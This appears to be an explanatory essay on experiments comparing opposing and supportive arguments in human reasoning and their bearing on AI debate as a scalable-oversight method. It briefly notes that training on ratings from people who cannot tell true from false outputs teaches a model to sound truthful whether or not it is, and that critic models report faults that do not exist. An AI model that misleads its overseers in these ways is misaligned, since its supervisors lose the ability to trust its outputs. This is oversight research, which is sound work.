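# Opposing and supportive feedback: effects on reasoning, and what they imply for AI debate

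## The comparison and the inference at issue

Opposing feedback is an argument against the answer someone has given, or for a rival answer, while supportive feedback is an argument for the answer given. Psychologists have compared how the two affect the accuracy of people's reasoning, and their results now interest researchers who study how to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a well-known proposal called debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a person or a weaker AI model decides which is right. Findings that people reason better against an opponent than among supporters are an obvious thing to cite in favour of debate. How far they support it depends on what the experiments compared, and on the assumptions needed to apply results from students solving puzzles to people supervising AI systems.

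### One puzzle, two arguments

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The tempting answer is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. In *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) gave this puzzle and two similar ones to 42 students in Paris. Each student answered, justified the answer, and then read one printed argument from an earlier participant. The researchers had selected four arguments of about the same length for each puzzle, two for the correct answer and two for the tempting one, and assigned them to students at random.

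A student who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball problem may be shown an argument that supports her answer: the bat costs $1 and the total is $1.10, so the ball has to cost 10 cents. Or she may be shown one that opposes it: a ball at 5 cents and a bat at $1.05 differ by $1 and add up to $1.10. Students with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched to it in 18 of 40 cases. Students with the right answer who read an argument for the wrong one never switched, in 35 cases. Only one student in the whole experiment changed an answer after reading a supportive argument.

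Opposition seems clearly better than support on puzzles like this, but the comparison is inherently uneven. An argument for the answer you already hold can keep you from abandoning a right answer, but it can hardly correct a wrong one unless it is so poor that you notice. The researchers also selected the opposing arguments that corrected these students to be sound arguments for the right answer. In other settings, someone who opposes a wrong answer may be defending another wrong answer.

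The *reasoner* is the person or model that gives an answer and may revise it. Besides opposing and supportive feedback, a reasoner can get neutral feedback, which takes no side. The simplest kind is asking the question again, which *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses as the baseline in its experiments on how language models revise answers. Such a baseline matters because reasoners sometimes change their answers without any opponent. In pilot studies, Trouche and colleagues found that about 5% of participants changed their answer merely while writing a justification for it.

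Opposition here means disagreeing with someone's conclusion, which is different from criticising their reasoning. Someone who agrees that a theorem is true may still find the hole in your proof, while someone who thinks it false may object without identifying any flaw. (Philosophers make a related distinction between disagreement and hostility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) reports Trudy Govier's distinction between the minimal adversariality that any disagreement involves and the aggressive kind.) If people improve because someone has examined their reasoning, a friendly reviewer would serve as well as an opponent, and an oversight method would not need two sides.

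### Three things a study can measure

The bat-and-ball experiment measured the reasoner's revised answer, whereas other studies score a group's joint answer. Trouche and colleagues also had students solve a logic puzzle alone and then discuss it in groups of three to five until they agreed. Of the 87 students in the analysis, 22% were right alone and 63% were right after the discussion. A joint answer depends on who happens to be in the group as well as on persuasion, since a group does well if it includes somebody who already knows the answer. In 11 of the 22 groups, at least one member had solved the puzzle alone, and all 11 reached the right answer. Three other groups also reached it, although none of their members had solved it alone.

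The third outcome is the verdict of a *judge*, a human or AI who decides between answers that others defend. A judge may not start with an answer of their own. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had people judge debates about short stories they had not read, and in 91% of the debates the judge began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. Neither debater opposes or supports a judge who is that undecided. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asks its judges for an answer before and after the debate, which makes each judge a reasoner as well. Most of the difficulty in applying the psychology to AI comes from treating judge and reasoner as the same role.

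### Oversight, debate, consultancy, critics

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines *scalable oversight* as the problem of how people can reliably supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The term also covers methods for solving it. Developers commonly train language models on human ratings of their outputs, a technique called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Michael and colleagues point out that if the raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this trains the model to sound truthful whether or not it is. Automatic checks help only where a program can recognise a good answer. Many tasks have subjective or fuzzy descriptions, as *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) notes, and for these a human has to verify the answers.

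*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) introduced *debate* as a game for training AI systems. Two systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements, then a judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and one side's gain is the other's loss. The hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that training on this reward favours honesty. In many later experiments, researchers assign one debater to defend the right answer and the other a wrong one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes this game from "multi-agent debate", a looser use of the word, in which several models discuss a question and settle it by majority vote. Studies of multi-agent debate have no judge, so they measure revised or joint answers.

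*Consultancy* is the one-sided baseline against which debate is compared. A single AI system, or a human expert standing in for one, argues for one answer before a judge, who can ask questions in many versions and then decides. In Michael and colleagues' version, the consultant defends the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half, and gets twice the space per turn so that the judge has as much to read as in a debate. They meant it as a worst case of training on human ratings. Elasky and colleagues object that requiring a consultant to defend an answer it would not endorse makes debate look better than it should. In their "open consultancy", the system argues for the answer it produced itself. Consultancy is easy to confuse with supportive feedback, but a consultant gives support only when it defends the answer the judge already favours. When it defends the other answer,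 it gives opposition, whereas a debate gives the judge both.

A *critic* is a model that looks for faults in another model's answer, with or without a debate. In the experiments of Elasky and colleagues, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. Because this critic can agree, it resembles a checker more than an advocate. A critic's comments can also go directly to a human reviewer. Critics sometimes report faults that do not exist.

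### Corrections and corruptions

Feedback can turn wrong answers into right ones, and it can do the reverse. Let *p* be the share of answers that are right at the start. The correction rate *c* is the share of wrong answers that become right after feedback, and the corruption rate *e* is the share of right answers that become wrong. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)*c* − *pe*.

*Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) sets out this accounting for systems that call language models several times, and Yang and colleagues had given an equivalent formula two years earlier. The formula is an identity, so it holds for any set of answers scored by the same rule before and after feedback, and it requires no assumptions about psychology. Opposition therefore raises accuracy only if *c*/*e* exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*), the odds that the first answer was right.

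Suppose, with invented numbers, that opposing feedback corrects 45% of wrong answers and corrupts 6% of right ones, so that *c*/*e* is 7.5. For every 100 questions:

| Right at first | *p*/(1 − *p*) | Corrected | Corrupted | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 22.5 | 3.0 | +19.5 points |
| 90 | 9 | 4.5 | 5.4 | −0.9 points |
| 95 | 19 | 2.25 | 5.7 | −3.45 points |

At the same correction and corruption rates, the feedback greatly helps a reasoner who is right half the time but slightly harms one who is right 90% of the time. Reitich observes that at 95% accuracy, no correction rate can make up for a corruption rate above 1 in 19. The corruption rate here is 6%, so even an opponent who corrected every mistake would leave this reasoner worse off.

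Repeating the feedback does not avoid the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) applies the same arithmetic over many rounds. If the two rates stay fixed, accuracy approaches *c*/(*c* + *e*) wherever it started, which is 88% with the invented rates. A reasoner who starts at 50% rises to about 70% after one round and 79% after two, while one who starts at 90% falls towards 88%. Fixed rates are a strong assumption, since a person who has resisted one argument may well resist the next.

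Support has correction and corruption rates too, so comparing it with opposition requires both sets of rates. Opposition leads to higher accuracy than support if its additional correction rate, multiplied by 1 − *p*, exceeds its additional corruption rate, multiplied by *p*. When supportive arguments change almost no answers, as with the bat-and-ball problem, the question is essentially whether opposition improves accuracy at all. In that experiment *c* was 45% and *e* was zero, so opposition could not lower accuracy at any starting point. Whether opposition helps with other questions and other reasoners therefore depends largely on how much *e* rises.

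Reading another model's solutions can greatly raise or lower a model's accuracy. Reitich gave the language model Llama 3.2 worked solutions by another model, Mistral, to 500 arithmetic problems. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, so its accuracy fell from 84% to 67%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and lost 10 of its 173 right ones, so its accuracy rose from 35% to 85%. A worked solution may agree or disagree with the reader's own answer, so this experiment does not test the effect of opposition, but it shows that the correction and corruption rates depend on the whole set-up and not on one model alone. The two rates can also rise together. Yang and colleagues compared telling a small Llama model to look for errors in its answers with repeating the question. Averaged over three tests, the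 instruction to look for errors raised the correction rate from 29% to 49% and the corruption rate from 9% to 32%.

If a judge only marks a fixed answer as right or wrong, the answer never changes, so it can't be corrected or corrupted. Reitich therefore classifies errors in such verdicts as false positives (wrong answers accepted) or false negatives (right answers rejected). The formula applies to a judge only if the experimenters asked for the judge's own answer first.

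### From human argument to AI oversight

The inference from the psychology to debate-style oversight has four premises, the second of which is supposed to follow from the first, and a conclusion:

1. People judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own.
2. So opposing argument improves their answers more than supportive argument does.
3. This also holds for assigned opposition, and for questions that are not provable problems.
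4. AI debaters, and the judges who hear them, are like human arguers in the relevant respects.
5. So opposition is a sound basis for the oversight of AI.

The first two premises come from the argumentative theory of reasoning, which holds that people's capacity to reason evolved for exchanging arguments. Mercier, one of the theory's two originators, holds that the more opinions conflict, the more people evaluate arguments instead of producing them, and the better the outcome. But premise 2 doesn't follow from premise 1, because a reasoner who is strict with every argument that contradicts her will keep all her mistakes. Premise 2 requires people to reject bad opposing arguments and accept good ones, which means a high *c* and a low *e* in the formula.

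Premise 3 extends the claim from provable problems to questions where a demonstration is hard to check, and from sincere dissent to assigned opposition. A provable problem is one whose right answer can be demonstrated to someone who got it wrong. Psychologists call this an "intellective task", and the bat and ball problem is a textbook example. Scalable oversight is for questions on which the supervisor cannot easily check a demonstration. Sincere dissent comes from someone who holds the opposing view, while assigned opposition comes from someone told to argue a side, such as a devil's advocate. The printed arguments in the Paris experiment came from people who had given those answers themselves, but AI debaters usually argue the side they are told to.

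Premise 4 makes the inference an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the form of such an argument: one thing resembles another in known respects and has some further feature, so the other has that feature too. Critics usually attack the resemblance. Some writers have already drawn this analogy. Mercier (2025), in *Reasoning and Argumentation*, remarks that discussions between chatbots appear to reproduce the good effects of human discussion. Pecher (2026), in *Social Reasoning in Machines*, goes further and suggests that reasoning together may be better for any reasoner, biological or not. Both are writing about discussion among models that can change their answers, which a debater with a fixed side cannot do. Mercier also says the human benefit depends on group members disagreeing while sharing the same incentives, and debaters do not share incentives when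 only one of them can win.

Each premise can be false even if the others are true, and each needs a different test. The first three are about people, and psychologists have run experiments on all of them. Testing the fourth requires trials with AI systems as reasoners, debaters, critics and judges. There is also a separate argument for debate. Irving and colleagues base it on the incentives of the game, and leave it to experiments to determine whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. Debate could therefore work even if people learned nothing from being contradicted.

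## Whether people judge arguments better than they make them

The claim that people judge other people's arguments more strictly than their own comes from the argumentative theory of reasoning, which the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber set out in a 2011 paper, *Why do humans reason?*, and developed in a 2017 book, *The Enigma of Reason*. Psychologists had long known that people fail simple logical tasks and look for evidence that suits what they already believe. The usual explanation was that reasoning is for improving one's own beliefs and works badly. Mercier and Sperber think reasoning has a different function and performs it well.

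### From persuasion to bias and laziness

Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" in a narrow sense, to mean finding reasons for a conclusion or assessing the reasons that someone else offers. Most inferences involve no attention to reasons, as when you see a friend's face and know that she is annoyed. Mercier and Sperber hold that the main function of reasoning is to exchange arguments. They use "function" as biologists do, to mean the effect that explains why a trait evolved and persisted.

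The evolutionary argument starts from the fact that people depend heavily on what others tell them, even though others may be mistaken or lying. If listeners believe everyone, they will be exploited, but if they believe only a few trusted people, they will miss a lot of true information. Arguments help by giving listeners a reason to accept a claim they wouldn't take on trust. In an example from Mercier's *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Sarah plans to take subway line A and may well ignore Martin if he just tells her to take line B. If he adds that line A wasn't working that morning, she will probably change her plans. He gets his message across and she avoids a wasted trip, so both have a reason to keep exchanging arguments.

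Speakers and listeners need different things from an argument. A speaker who wants to persuade has little use for reasons against his own view, so we would expect him to look only for reasons that support it, which is myside bias. We would also expect him to be lazy about anticipating objections. Suppose Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn because his commute would be shorter. Sarah could reply that her commute would be longer, that it would take her through unsafe areas, or that she has had the longer commute for years. Preparing answers to all of these would take Martin more effort than waiting to hear which one she raises.

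Sarah, the listener, is misled if she accepts bad arguments and misses useful information if she rejects good ones. Mercier therefore expects listeners to be both demanding and objective, as opposing feedback requires.

The last step concerns how much of each activity goes on. Someone thinking alone mostly produces reasons. Conversation adds other people's reasons to evaluate, and disagreement makes the evaluation careful, because people tend to wave through arguments for conclusions they share. Mercier's predictions depend on both factors:

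| | Little or no conflict | Conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning alone | People find reasons for what they already think and accept weak ones | People choose whichever option is easiest to justify |
| Hearing an argument without being able to discuss it | An inconclusive argument meets a firm opinion: people think of counterarguments and keep their view, or hold it more strongly | A strong argument meets a firm opinion, or a decent one meets a weak opinion: people change their minds |
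| Discussion | Reasons for the shared view pile up unexamined | The best-defended view, usually the best available, has the most influence |

"Conflict" in the middle row means conflict in the listener's own mind, so an argument that contradicts her but is too weak to trouble her counts as little conflict. The row is therefore hard to test unless someone measures the argument's strength separately, because otherwise any argument that fails to persuade can count as too weak.

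### How much depends on evolution

Evolutionary explanations of mental abilities are easy to invent and hard to check. Several of the commentaries printed with the 2011 paper accept much of what Mercier and Sperber say about how people reason but dispute their evolutionary explanation for it. Jean-Louis Dessalles objects that natural selection does not act on groups, so better shared knowledge cannot explain why individuals argue. He thinks they argue to advertise their skill at detecting lies and errors, which brings them status. Jonathan Evans grants that reasoning may have begun as argument, but thinks humans then used it to solve new problems and anticipate the future. His example is climate policy, which now involves detailed thinking aided by computer models. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Kritika Yegnashankaran think private reasoning may be an internal version of conversation whose function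 is still to form new beliefs.

Mercier's later account partly answers Dessalles's objection because it gives each party an individual benefit. Speakers persuade people who don't fully trust them, and listeners learn things they would otherwise have dismissed. The psychologist Ira Noveck asked what would falsify Mercier and Sperber's theory. In *Replies to Critics* (2019), they respond that they infer the function of reasoning from how well its structure fits that function. The theory would therefore fail if reasoning lacked the features they attribute to it, and it would be weaker if another function explained those features better. For example, evidence that people are deeply biased against reasons that challenge their views would count against the theory.

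Opposing feedback could help people even if the evolutionary explanation were wrong. It requires that they judge arguments better than they make them, whether because of evolution or upbringing. But the explanation does affect what else to expect. If people argue to show off, as Dessalles thinks, they should be good at finding faults in other people's arguments, but they have less reason to admit that an argument against them is right.

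### Rejecting your own argument

When people seem harsher on others' arguments than on their own, the others' arguments may just be worse. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by having people evaluate arguments they had written a few minutes earlier, presented as someone else's. The method relies on choice blindness, people's frequent failure to notice when an experimenter has secretly switched their answer.

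In the first experiment, 237 US residents answered five short logic problems online, choosing one of five answers to each and writing an explanation. They then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer and an answer and argument attributed to another participant, and could change their answer. On the fourth problem, the reminder was false. The researchers told participants who had been wrong that they had chosen the correct option, and told those who had been right that they had chosen the most common wrong one. The answer and argument attributed to another participant were in fact the ones they had given themselves.

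When the researchers later described the trick, 53% of participants said they had noticed it. Of the 47% who had not, 56% rejected their own argument and kept the answer they had supposedly given. They distinguished fairly well between right and wrong answers, rejecting their argument in 66% of cases when it supported a wrong answer and 41% when it supported the right one.

A second experiment, with 174 people, tested whether people were this critical while writing their arguments. Participants gave a quick answer, then wrote an argument for it and could change the answer while writing. Fewer people noticed the later switch (46%). Among those who missed it, 24% of people whose first answer was right had changed it while writing, compared with 20% of those whose first answer was wrong, so writing an argument didn't make people more likely to drop wrong answers than right ones. When the same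 people read their own arguments as a stranger's, they rejected 69% of the arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones.

Excluding everyone who noticed the trick is a worry, because these people tended to have done better on the problems. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a Discover magazine piece about the study, raises the possibility that some of those who remained weren't paying much attention to the problems or to their own answers. Inattention could explain why they failed to recognise their own arguments, but it doesn't easily explain why they rejected bad arguments more often than good ones. On most of the problems without a switch, the participants who noticed the trick also rejected more arguments for wrong answers than for right ones.

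I would put more weight on two other limitations.

The switch changed both who seemed to have written the argument and whether the reader agreed with its conclusion, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two. Trouche and colleagues think agreement is what matters, and that people are lazy about any argument whose conclusion they share, whoever wrote it.

The gain in accuracy was also smaller than it looks. Among people who missed the switch in the first experiment, the share of right answers rose from 41% to 62%. But the switch had already attributed the right answer to everyone who had been wrong. If they had all kept the answers attributed to them, 59% would have been right. Measured from those attributed answers, the participants' own arguments led them to correct 26 of 44 wrong answers (59%) and give up 22 of 64 right ones (34%). At those rates, opposing arguments raise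 accuracy only for people who start out right less than about 63% of the time. People would probably give up right answers less often if they really believed them, since these participants had found the wrong answer convincing a few minutes before. Still, people can reject bad arguments clearly more often than good ones and gain only a few points of accuracy.

### When belief distorts evaluation

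Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether you believe its conclusion. In experiments with syllogisms, people accept most arguments for believable conclusions, valid or not. When the conclusion is unbelievable, they reject more arguments and are better at telling valid ones from invalid ones. Mercier and Sperber can explain this pattern easily, since selective laziness would produce it.

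Wanting a claim to be false has a similar effect. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards, showing for example E, K, 4 and 7, and choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is E and 7, because only a vowel with an odd number breaks the rule. About 10% of people working alone get this right. Mercier and Sperber describe an experiment by Dawson and colleagues in which the rule was a stereotype about a group. When the stereotype was negative and the participants belonged to the group, more than half chose the right cards, against fewer than 20% in the other conditions. People seem able to look for counterexamples when they want to find them. But trying to refute the rule leads to the right answer in this task, so the result doesn't show whether people would accept a well-supported claim that they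 didn't want to be true.

Some evidence suggests that people are biased when they judge arguments. In a 1979 experiment by Lord and colleagues, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters crime. The methods were almost identical, yet participants rated the study that contradicted their opinion as much more poorly conducted. Mercier and Sperber reply that the participants already had an opinion and were mostly producing counterarguments, even though the researchers had asked them to evaluate the studies. But if fair assessment counts as evaluation and unfair assessment counts as production, no result could ever show that evaluation is biased. Many people who receive opposing feedback are also in a similar position to the participants, since they have already given an answer and may want to defend it.

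Recent experiments have compared how much prior belief and argument quality affect people's ratings of arguments. In *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*, Deans-Browne and Singmann (2025) asked people how much they believed political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and had them rate arguments for those claims. Participants rated good arguments above bad ones in all three experiments, but belief had the larger maximum effect. It was roughly three times that of quality in the first experiment, according to Hedrih (2025) in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions*. In the third, the researchers made left-leaning and right-leaning arguments from essentially the same contradictory sentences, reordered to end in opposite conclusions. Participants preferred the version that suited their politics. In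 *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of bias in 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

The ratio of three to one depends on the materials. If the bad arguments had been worse, quality would have looked more important. *Differential Memory for Belief-Congruent versus Belief-Incongruent Arguments* (Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues, 2025) reports a more telling result. Its 112 American participants rated arguments from 1 to 6. Good arguments scored 0.68 points more than internally inconsistent ones, while moving from the strongest disbelief in a claim to the strongest belief added about 1.2 points. If people are selectively lazy, the gap between good and inconsistent arguments should be wider among those who disagree with the conclusion. The researchers found no evidence of this on political questions,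 though a sample of this size could miss a small difference, and rating an argument is not the same as changing an answer because of it.

Some influence of prior belief is reasonable. In Bayesian terms, the odds that a claim is true after you hear some evidence equal the prior odds multiplied by a ratio, which is how likely the evidence is if the claim is true divided by how likely it is if the claim is false. If you give a claim one chance in ten (odds of 1 to 9) and hear evidence that is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, the odds become 3 to 9, or one chance in four. You have weighed the evidence correctly and still think the claim is probably false. Mercier likewise points out that people may reject a conclusion even though they have evaluated the argument properly. This is a good defence of people who don't change their minds but a weaker defence of the ratings,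 because Deans-Browne, Roth and colleagues had told participants to rate how well the evidence supported the conclusion, which is closer to asking for the ratio than for the final odds.

Distrusting the speaker may distort people's judgment of an argument less than disbelieving its conclusion does. Mercier and Sperber report that when people read equally strong arguments from highly trusted and highly distrusted sources, the source did not seem to affect their evaluations. They also point out that people may privately recognise a good argument but refuse to say so, as when a party member is bothered by a criticism of the party's platform but publicly rejects it.

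A correct argument can also fail because it doesn't address the listener's mistake. Say a man buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. He has made $20, but some people subtract $10 because he paid more to buy the horse back than he had sold it for. Laura Macchi and Maria Bagassi found that showing these people the correct calculation did not change their minds unless the explanation dealt with the supposed loss. Mercier and Sperber reply that this was not a group discussion, and that their theory doesn't imply that people can always turn a right answer into a convincing reason. They concede that the theory would have a serious problem if such failures were more common than successes. In a discussion, the person who is wrong can say where they think the loss occurs, which gives someone else the chance to explain why there isn't one.

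### Correcting yourself without an opponent

People sometimes reason well alone, and several commentators think the 2011 paper gives this too little weight. Wim De Neys cites evidence that people take longer over problems in which the tempting answer conflicts with logic, even though they often still give it. Brain areas involved in detecting conflict also become active when they make these errors. He concludes that people try to reason logically even when they have no one to argue with, and that those who succeed are better at suppressing the tempting answer. Evans adds that the ability to solve new problems is correlated with general intelligence and working memory, which would be odd if solitary reasoning were useless.

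Mercier and Sperber think people can learn to step back from their own opinions, though this works against a natural tendency. Mercier adds that people reasoning alone revise their views when they cannot find good enough reasons for them, and that hearing counterarguments in a discussion can make their later private reasoning more balanced. For the same reason, Mercier, Boudry and colleagues recommend in *Natural born arguers* (2017) that teachers expose students to as many arguments against their positions as possible.

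Having to justify a choice to other people can even worsen reasoning. The commentary by Terry Connolly and Jochen Reb describes their work on the decoy effect, in which an option becomes more attractive when people are also offered one that is clearly inferior to it. Asking people to justify their choice to others increased the effect, whereas prompting them to think about regret eliminated it. An opponent is therefore only one way to get someone to examine an answer, which is another reason to compare opposition with neutral prompts as well as with support.

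### Disagreement with a common interest

Mercier sets two conditions for good discussion, disagreement and shared incentives, which serve different purposes. Without disagreement, nobody examines the arguments. People who share a main aim can still disagree about how to achieve it. Mercier and Sperber give the example of twelve Quakers who campaigned against the British slave trade. All of them opposed slavery, and they might have talked one another into demanding immediate emancipation, which was then unrealistic. They decided to try to end the trade first, perhaps because they still disagreed about how best to end slavery.

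The common interest in finding the truth matters because people who want to win treat the other side's arguments as something to rebut. In their 2011 paper, Mercier and Sperber are optimistic about how people evaluate arguments only when those people are "after the truth rather than trying to win a debate". On questions without a provable answer, they expect good arguments to prevail but accept that the truth may not.

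The theory does not directly predict what happens when professional advocates argue before a passive judge. Each advocate wants to win, so neither has a reason to concede a good point, and all the impartial evaluation is left to the judge. A judge who has no stake and wants the right answer fits the theory's description of an objective listener. But according to the theory, disagreement makes listeners demanding, and an undecided judge disagrees with neither side. A silent judge also cannot raise the objection that would force a lazy advocate to find a better argument. The opposing advocate can, but only if he notices the objection and expects it to help his case.

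## Opposing and supporting arguments on problems with a provable answer

Opposing arguments are most likely to persuade people on puzzles with a provable answer, because someone who has the right answer can show others why it is right. Trouche and colleagues therefore used such puzzles to test whether people respond to the content of an argument or to the confidence of the person making it. If confidence mattered most even on these puzzles, it would probably matter at least as much on less clear-cut ones. But the researchers acknowledge that if arguments mattered most on these puzzles, confidence could still matter more elsewhere.

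### Paul, Linda and Patrick

Most of their experiments with adults use the same puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is unmarried. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her. Most people answer that it cannot be determined, because they aren't told whether Linda is married.

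To test the role of confidence, the researchers gave this puzzle to 215 people online and asked how sure they were of their answers and reasons. Each person answered, justified the answer and then read an argument against it. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 switched to the right one after reading the proof, and 62 of them could then explain it correctly. None of the 19 people who had solved the puzzle switched after reading an argument for the usual wrong answer.

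To test whether the proof merely sounded convincing, the researchers kept the same arguments but changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person. The answer to that question cannot be determined, since it depends on whether Linda is married, and the old proof is irrelevant to it. Only 1 of the 26 people who had the right answer abandoned it. In case they had picked an unusually persuasive argument, the researchers also repeated the experiment with five arguments for each side, drawn at random from those that earlier participants had written. This time 41 of 83 wrong answers changed. The original proof was the second least persuasive of the six arguments for the right answer.

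In another follow-up, everyone read an argument for each answer, as the judge of a debate does. Of 50 people with the usual wrong answer, 21 switched to the right one, about the same share as when people read only the opposing argument. Adding an argument for their own answer therefore did not make them noticeably less likely to switch. This is the closest these experiments come to a debate, although the readers had already committed to an answer and only five of them had started with the right one.

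| Experiment | Arguments each person read | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bat and ball, and two similar puzzles | One opposing | 18 of 40 (45%) | 0 of 35 |
| Paul and Linda | One opposing | 65 of 166 (39%) | 0 of 19 |
| Paul and Linda, arguments drawn at random | One opposing | 41 of 83 (49%) | 0 of 20 |
| Paul and Linda, both sides | One for each answer | 21 of 50 (42%) | 0 of 5 |
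| Paul and Linda, changed question | One for each answer | – | 1 of 26 (4%) |

### How low the corruption rate really is

The bat-and-ball result of no corruptions in 35 cases is compatible with a true corruption rate of up to about 8%. At that rate, there would still be about one chance in twenty of seeing none, since 0.92³⁵ is roughly 0.05. The uncertainty is even larger because the 35 cases came from only 23 students. Even a rate below 8% could cancel the gains for accurate reasoners. By the accuracy formula, someone who is right 90% of the time and has a correction rate of 45% stops gaining once the corruption rate reaches 5%, because 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.9 × 0.05.

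Across the three experiments in which people read a single opposing argument, they corrected 124 of 289 wrong answers (43%) and abandoned none of 74 right ones. With so few right answers tested, the true corruption rate could still be as high as about 4%. At that rate, a reasoner who is right 90% of the time would still gain slightly, because the break-even rate is 4.8%, but one who is right 95% of the time would lose, because the break-even rate is 2.3%. Opposing arguments clearly help people who usually get the puzzle wrong, raising the share of right answers from 10% to 45% in the main online experiment.

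The corruption rate might also be higher with other reasoners or other arguments. Trouche and colleagues counted a "yes" as right only if the person could justify it, and left out nine people who said yes for other reasons. This is reasonable for testing whether people who understand a proof can be talked out of it, but people who are right by luck or on a hunch may be easier to mislead.

The wrong arguments were also familiar. Almost everyone thinks of the objection that Linda's marital status is unknown, and those who solve the puzzle have presumably thought of it and seen why it fails. A skilled opponent might instead come up with a false argument that the reasoner has never considered. The changed question doesn't test this either, since the misleading argument there was a proof of something else and wasn't designed to fool the reader.

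There is much less evidence on supportive arguments than on opposing ones. Only the bat-and-ball experiment tested support on its own, in at most 51 of its 126 trials, and the researchers looked only at whether people changed their answers. A supportive argument might also help someone justify a right answer they had guessed, or make them more confident in a wrong one, but neither effect would be visible in that measure. The later experiments asked for a new justification after the argument, but none had a condition with support alone. The results show that opposition corrects wrong answers far more often than support does, but they provide little evidence on whether support improves understanding.

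### When the truth wins

Trouche and colleagues had students discuss the same logic puzzle, Paul and Linda, in groups. All 11 analyzed groups with at least one solver reached the right answer. In five of them, a single solver persuaded members who all agreed on the same wrong answer. Psychologists call it "truth wins" when one member with the right answer is enough for the group to adopt it.

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin explained the pattern by how demonstrable the answer is. Laughlin and Ellis (1986) give four conditions for demonstrability. The group must agree on a system of concepts for solving the problem, and it must have enough information. Members who cannot solve the problem must know enough to recognise a right solution when someone proposes it. Members who can solve it must have the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate the solution to the others. Demonstrability therefore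 depends on the people as well as the problem, so a proof that would convince a mathematician may not be demonstrable to a supervisor who can't follow it.

The condition about shared concepts failed in one group studied by Trouche and colleagues. A member had found the right answer, but the group settled on "cannot be determined" because widowers and people in civil unions might be neither "married" nor "not married". The researchers found this defensible and excluded the group from their analysis. Counting it as a failure would make the record 11 successes in 12 groups.

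Fewer students also understood the solution than the joint answers suggest. Afterwards, the students worked alone on two new puzzles. One had the same structure as the original. The other was different enough that the right answer was "cannot be determined", so nobody could solve both by always answering yes. Only 39% of the students solved both, as did only 31 of the 55 students whose groups had got the original puzzle right.

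*Correct Me if I'm Wrong* found a similar gap with a problem about the emissions needed to stabilise carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Before talking, 52.5% of the people in pairs chose the right answer. The pairs' joint answers were right 65% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers then asked each member privately what they would have chosen, 52.5% chose the right answer, the same share as before talking. Larger groups reached 75%, compared with 38% for people who worked alone throughout.

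The best-known demonstration of the benefits of discussion uses the Wason selection task, a puzzle about which cards to turn over to test a rule. Moshman and Geil (1998), in *Collaborative Reasoning*, found that about 9% of students solved it alone. Trouche and colleagues report that the figure was 70% to 80% for students who discussed it in small groups. This is more than we would expect from "truth wins", the idea that a group succeeds when one member has the right answer and convinces the rest. If 9% of people can solve the puzzle alone, even a group of six has only a 43% chance of including a solver (1 − 0.91⁶). Some groups must have started from several wrong answers and worked out the right one together. Members of such a group can improve one another's answers by pointing out mistakes, without anyone defending the right answer at the start.

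Other researchers have replicated the improvement, though usually with a smaller gain. Massolo, Traversi and Alfonso (2024), in *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning*, cite one study in which the success rate rose from 9% for individuals to 50% for groups, and a Japanese study in which it rose from 20% to 63%. The largest dataset, *DeliData* (2021), contains 500 online discussions of the Wason task by groups of two to five people. According to *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), 64% of these groups did better after the discussion than before, though a group could improve without fully solving the task.

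In *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues (2015) asked people to estimate how well individuals and groups would do on the Wason task. Every sample, including one of psychologists who study reasoning, underestimated how much better groups do than individuals.

### Seeing the answers without the arguments

A group discussion gives people other members' answers as well as their arguments, and the answers alone might be enough to change their minds. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) separated the two in an experiment with 226 first-year students in Lyon, in 12 classes of 11 to 25. The students first worked alone on the bat-and-ball and Paul and Linda puzzles, writing down an answer about once a minute. In six classes, they then discussed each puzzle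 with the people sitting around them. In the other six, they could look at their neighbours' answers but not talk.

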